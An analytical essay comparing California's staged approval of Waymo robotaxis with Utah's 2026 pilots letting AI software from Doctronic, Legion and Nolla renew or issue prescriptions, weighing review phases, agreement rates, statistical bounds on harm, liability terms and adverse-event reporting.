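Regulators who can't rule out a hidden hazard can still limit how many people it hurts. Under staged permission, a system begins with few cases and close supervision, and regulators widen its approval as it meets set conditions. Robotaxis reached paying passengers this way, and since January 2026 Utah has been trying a version of this approach with software that prescribes drugs.

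### How robotaxi permission widened

Waymo's permission in California grew over about ten years:

| What the state allowed | When |
|---|---|
| Testing with a driver at the wheel | 2014 |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | October 2018 |
| Paid rides with a safety driver | Early 2022 |
| Free public rides with no driver | November 2022 |
| Paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco | August 2023 |
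| Paid driverless rides in Los Angeles and on the San Francisco Peninsula, including freeways | March 2024 |

Most steps changed only one or two things. Waymo could remove the driver before it could charge for driverless rides, and it served one city before others. It also chose to move more slowly than California required. After the state allowed it on freeways, Waymo waited 20 months before taking the public onto them, and its employees rode first. The state can also reverse a step, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

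None of these steps required a particular crash rate, and early on there were too few driverless miles to calculate one. When Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, its safety report covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators and 65,000 with nobody at the wheel. At the recent benchmark rate for Phoenix, human drivers would have had about 12 injury crashes in 6.1 million miles and 0.13 in 65,000. The case for removing the operator was therefore based almost entirely on miles driven with an operator on board.

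To use those miles, Waymo simulated what its cars would have done each time if the operator hadn't taken over. It counted 29 collisions that the operators had prevented, along with 18 that happened. Medical pilot programs need a similar review. When a doctor blocks a prescription chosen by the software, the patient is safe, but someone still has to judge what the prescription would have done.

### Three pilots in Utah

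Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to waive state rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. Only licensed people may prescribe drugs, so the state's Division of Professional Licensing agrees not to enforce that rule against a company's software while the company follows a set plan. The state says this arrangement is not an endorsement.

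The first company was Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. Its software renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including blood pressure pills, antidepressants and birth control. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If nothing looks wrong, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it sends the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

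Doctronic's agreement with Utah reduces physician review of its AI prescription refills in stages. Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which both sides signed in October 2025 despite its title, requires physicians to review every decision before the prescription goes out for the first 250 patients, and after it goes out for the next 1,000. Review then falls to a monthly sample of 5–10%. Two published accounts differ from these terms and from each other. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes physician review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second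 phase.

Legion's software also renews prescriptions, but only for psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. The software must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Nolla's software goes further by issuing new prescriptions. A patient scans their face with a phone app and fills in a medical history. The AI then rates the severity of their acne and picks from eight topical treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026).

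| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Renews 191 drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Diagnoses acne and prescribes one of eight drugs |
| Reviewed before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 prescriptions |
| Reviewed after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Reviewed from then on | 5–10% a month | A random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

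Nolla has the most freedom but the fewest early reviews. That is defensible if the drugs' only side effects are irritation and dryness, as its chief executive says. The larger risk is probably that the app mistakes another skin condition for acne and delays the right treatment.

Doctronic's plan is harder to defend because it covers 191 drugs. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one prescription, the average would be 1.3 patients per drug. Popular drugs would have dozens of patients and many others none, yet all 191 would move to the next phase together. This is a little like approving a car for every road in the state after watching it make 250 trips. The version that Hooper Lundy describes would be much stricter. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes of drug, so physicians would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before any went out unchecked.

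Utah is expanding the program anyway. In October it approved three more pilots that could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated presentation to the medical board, asked for help evaluating about 40 new proposals.

### Doctronic's first five months

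Doctronic released results from its first five months in May 2026. Its own physicians did the reviewing, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports work out roughly like this:

| Of every 1,000 requests | |
|---|---|
| **The AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| The first physician agreed | 655 |
| The first physician wanted more information, but a second agreed with the AI | 43 |
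| Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| **The AI sent the case to a physician** | **280** |
| The physician thought this was right | 193 |
| The physician thought it was too cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%.

The 97% figure is too favorable to the software because a second physician reviewed a case only when the first had disagreed with the AI. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first accepted, and had doubted 9% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in about 596 of the 720 cases, or 83%. The same software could therefore score 97%, 91% or 83%, depending on how physicians reviewed its decisions. The 91% is the fairest figure because it comes from one independent opinion per case.

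Reviewers also judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered", so their judgments didn't cover whether it had gathered enough. When physicians didn't agree at first, they wanted things like lab results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A patient's kidneys may stop clearing a drug properly before any symptoms appear. If neither the software nor the reviewer has seen a recent blood test, both may wrongly approve the renewal.

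The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). A full medical record can show recent blood tests, diagnoses the patient didn't mention, and a doctor's decision to stop a drug, while a dispensing record shows little more than which drugs the patient collected. The office still decided against requiring full records, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could shut out the people the service is meant to help. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, and note any refusing patient's reasons.

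The office's main argument was that ordinary renewals often involve no better information. Covering doctors work through queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber. This is a fair point about ordinary practice, which critics idealize when they describe every renewal as a careful reassessment. But an emergency refill only supplies a patient until the prescriber is available, whereas Doctronic takes the prescriber's place. The office also conceded that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

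The office also relied on the safety of the drug list, which it said left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The same memorandum calls for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug.

About seven months after launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. The software had not yet issued a renewal without a physician's approval. The early figures therefore resemble those from Waymo's miles with an operator on board, but the numbers are much smaller.

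### Why agreement is not safety

The main evidence in these pilots is the agreement rate, the share of the software's decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made. It is easy to measure and available immediately, but dangerous software can still have a high agreement rate.

Legion must agree with physicians in more than 98% of its first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, so it can disagree at most four times in the first stage and nine times in the second. Physicians might refuse two of the first 250 renewals and eight of the next 1,000 because those patients had developed a serious problem. A program that approved every request would miss all ten patients who needed a doctor but still pass, because it would agree with the physicians 99.2% of the time in both stages.

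The missing figure is the share of bad renewals that the software stops. Ten such cases wouldn't be enough to estimate it well, because even if Legion's software stopped all ten, it could still miss about a quarter in the long run. Testers could get a better estimate by inventing patients with dangerous drug interactions or hidden warning signs and mixing them in with the real ones. Outside testers have already tried to trick Doctronic's software and found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. The office still thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

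Doctronic's agreement doesn't state which results would stop the pilot from moving to the next phase. Schedule B lists what the company must measure, including the agreement rate, how often patients ask for a human and, later, customer satisfaction. Doctronic would have failed Legion's standard with either the 91% or the 97%.

That doesn't prove Doctronic's software is worse, because the two companies handle different drugs and the first reviewers disagreed mostly by asking for more information. The State of Utah also told the medical board in a presentation that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors agree with each other 91% of the time, software that performed exactly like another doctor would have about a one-in-a-million chance of disagreeing with them four times or fewer in 250 cases. Legion could pass its first stage if psychiatric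 renewals are much more clear-cut than Doctronic's, or if automation bias leads its reviewers to accept what the software recommends. A regulator can tell these explanations apart by having some reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer.

Disagreements also vary in importance. Two hundred disagreements over whether to prescribe a 60-day or a 90-day supply matter less than one missed bleeding risk. Doctronic has rated the risk in each case where its physicians and software disagreed, and the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are the closest equivalent to Waymo's simulated collisions and are more informative than the agreement rate, but they cover only the errors the reviewers noticed.

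The evidence that helped persuade Utah to begin was even weaker. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic had compared its treatment plans with physicians' in 500 urgent care cases and found a match in 99.2%. The top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study tested a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

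### What 1,250 cases can rule out

If Doctronic finishes both review phases and no patient is seriously harmed, the upper confidence bound on the rate of serious harm, by the zero-event formula, is 3 divided by 1,250, or about 1 in 400. If the software then handled 100,000 renewals a year, serious harm to as many as 250 patients a year could still be consistent with the results of the review phases.

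Even that is generous, because a physician could block a bad renewal in the first 250 cases, so they can't show what happens without that check. The other 1,000 give an upper bound of about 1 in 333. The calculation also assumes that Doctronic would hear about every injury, but a patient who has a stroke may not think to tell a chatbot. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report only injuries "of which Participant becomes aware".

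Renewals are probably much safer than this, and a regulator could reasonably accept some uncertainty, as road regulators did when they let Waymo's cars carry passengers after few driverless miles. But it would take 30,000 cases without serious harm to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. The review phases can catch a system that often goes badly wrong, but they can't show that it is as safe as ordinary renewal, particularly as the plan includes no comparison group of patients renewing the same drugs in the ordinary way.

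Rare errors are easier to find in the final phase because the number of cases keeps growing. Suppose Doctronic handles 10,000 renewals a month, of which ten are dangerous, and physicians review a random 5%. The chance that they review at least one dangerous renewal is about 40% in any month and 78% over three months. By then, about 30 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

Choosing renewals for review by risk would work better than choosing them at random. If 200 of the 10,000 renewals were for blood thinners, a random 5% sample would include about ten of them. With the same 500 reviews, physicians could check all 200 and 300 others. Utah has moved in this direction. Its May memorandum proposed extra questions about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, up-to-date lab results, and a physician visit at about 90 days and then twice a year. It also proposed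 removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. These conditions fit the software's operational design domain to the risk of each drug, which a single rule for 191 drugs can't do.

### The call for suspension

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. It also complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

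The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A physician was still approving every renewal, and other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The state also said it could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks. (It added that board members should have deliberated in a public meeting before writing.)

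The state had the better argument about the immediate danger, because suspending a system that can't act without a physician protects few patients. But that argument applies only during the first phase. The board's complaint about being left out was stronger. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the five specialists overseeing the program included no doctors. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised the concerns that led Utah to propose removing flecainide, so consulting them earlier might have produced a safer initial list. The state has since set up a working group with the medical board.

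The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the suspension, drawing on a critique in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Sara Gerke and colleagues. By Public Citizen's account, Gerke and colleagues consider monitoring a treatment, adjusting the dose and reassessing the patient to be core medical work, better suited to licensed professionals than to software. They also warn, as does Michelle Mello in a separate article, that these pilots make human review occasional instead of continuous.

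Doctronic's software never adjusts a dose, so the first criticism concerns missed opportunities. A doctor who renews a blood pressure drug may notice that it has stopped working, while software that only renews prescriptions can at most refer the patient to someone who will act. How much patients lose depends on how often doctors notice such problems during ordinary renewals, which can be measured. The second criticism describes the purpose of the pilot. If reviewing every case does little good once software is accurate, occasional review may eventually be right, but 1,250 patients is early to adopt it.

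If the service helps people take their medicine, delaying it does harm. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take drugs as prescribed. But people skip their pills because of cost, side effects and forgetfulness as well as expired prescriptions, so the estimate doesn't show how many deaths a renewal chatbot would prevent. At about three months, the office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit come in later phases.

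### Who has authority over prescribing software

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News reports that some experts think the AI now falls under the jurisdiction of the FDA, which oversees software that directly affects medical care. The executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the agency's permission. Public Citizen cites legal scholars, including Gerke and colleagues and Mello, who think such systems are probably medical devices.

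Utah's waiver can't settle whether the company's software is a medical device under federal law, because Doctronic's agreement leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permission it needs. The exemption for software that only advises clinicians probably doesn't apply, because Doctronic's software deals directly with patients, and in the last phase no clinician would see most cases. The argument that it is a device therefore gets stronger at each stage, as the state's supervision gets lighter.

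Under one model that Utah is considering, the FDA would evaluate an AI's training and the state would supervise the AI through a "digital residency", much as new doctors work under supervision before they practice alone. This division of work would resemble the arrangement for cars. Without FDA involvement, each state would have to judge the software for itself, and few have the staff to do so.

Utah has learned from its first attempt at handling liability. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed striking the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, forbids such disclaimers from the start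 and requires the company to submit its terms before launch. Doctronic does have malpractice insurance that covers its AI, according to Medical Economics.

### Reporting harm

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or shortly afterwards. A June 2025 revision gave them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to the hospital or set off an airbag. They report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The agency publishes the reports, so outsiders could check Waymo's figures.

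The FDA keeps a public database of adverse events involving medical devices. Manufacturers must normally report within 30 days when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals and other facilities have reporting duties too, while individual doctors and patients can report voluntarily. In 2025 Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues examined the reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the system was inadequate for judging their safety.

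The FDA's reporting system developed around devices that break, such as pumps that stop or wires that snap. Software can overlook a tumor while running normally, and the doctor who eventually finds the tumor may not know that software read the first scan. If a company doesn't consider its software a device, it won't send the FDA any reports.

Utah asks for more in some respects. Doctronic's monthly reports must include:

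- how many renewals the software accepted and denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often they agreed
- complaints and known adverse outcomes
- excerpts from randomly chosen cases, both successful and unsuccessful

The first item is a count of exposure, which the FDA's database lacks. After about three months, Utah had received two reports and no word of a serious safety incident. In October the state announced partnerships with outside evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*. Nolla must remove names and other identifying details from patient data and share it with auditors the state has vetted. Utah still has no way to find injuries that nobody reports to the company.

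### When the software changes

Carmakers can update a car's software without asking NHTSA first, and a recall comes only after someone finds a defect.

The FDA has more control over an update before its release. A company that wants to make a significant change to a cleared device usually has to apply again, unless the agency has approved a change-control plan in advance. Congress authorized these plans in 2022. Each one describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. For example, a plan might let the maker of a retinal test retrain its software for a new camera and release the new version only if it still finds at least 87% of cases in a fixed set of images.

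This protects against a bad update better than anything robotaxis have. But it has the same limits as any test on stored images, so someone still has to monitor how the new version performs in clinics.

Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had judged 31% of its referrals too cautious. In the earlier breakdown, that change would ideally approve another 87 of every 1,000 requests. But if it also approved 5% of the 193 that physicians thought the AI was right to refer, about ten patients in every 1,000 would get a renewal for a request that should have gone to a doctor. The results so far include no such cases because the old settings referred those requests to doctors. Schedule B doesn't require Doctronic to restart its count of 250 patients after such a change.

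A recall also achieves less in medicine. New software makes a car's next trip safer, but correcting prescribing software doesn't help a patient who already has a 90-day supply of the wrong pills at home. The company has to identify and contact every patient whose prescription came from the faulty version, so it needs a record of which version made each decision. Doctronic must log every decision point, which should make this possible.

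### The missing count of exposure

Suppose the FDA receives 40 reports of serious injury involving one diagnostic product and 10 involving another. If hospitals used the first for four million patients and the second for 100,000, the first has 10 reports per million patients and the second has 100, so the second looks ten times as dangerous. A regulator who didn't know the number of patients would probably investigate the wrong product. The FDA warns that the reports it receives can't be used to calculate rates.

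Driving has this problem too, but Waymo publishes its mileage, and there are official estimates of how far people drive. Medicine usually lacks equivalent figures. A software company may know how many scans its product has read, but it rarely has to publish the number, and nobody routinely counts how often doctors do the same task without AI.

A count of prescriptions should include days of treatment, because a thousand renewals of 90 days expose patients to a drug for three times as long as a thousand renewals of 30 days. It should also be broken down by drug, type of patient and software version. Utah could then match Doctronic's renewals with hospital records and insurance claims, and do the same for similar patients who renewed the same drugs through a doctor. This would reveal injuries even if nobody had blamed the software for them.

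Such a comparison would need many more patients than the pilot's early phases include. If 10 in every 1,000 patients normally went to the hospital with a drug-related problem, reliably detecting a rise to 12 would take about 43,000 patients in each group. A successful renewal service could reach that number within a few years, but the comparison will be possible only if Utah requires the records from the start.
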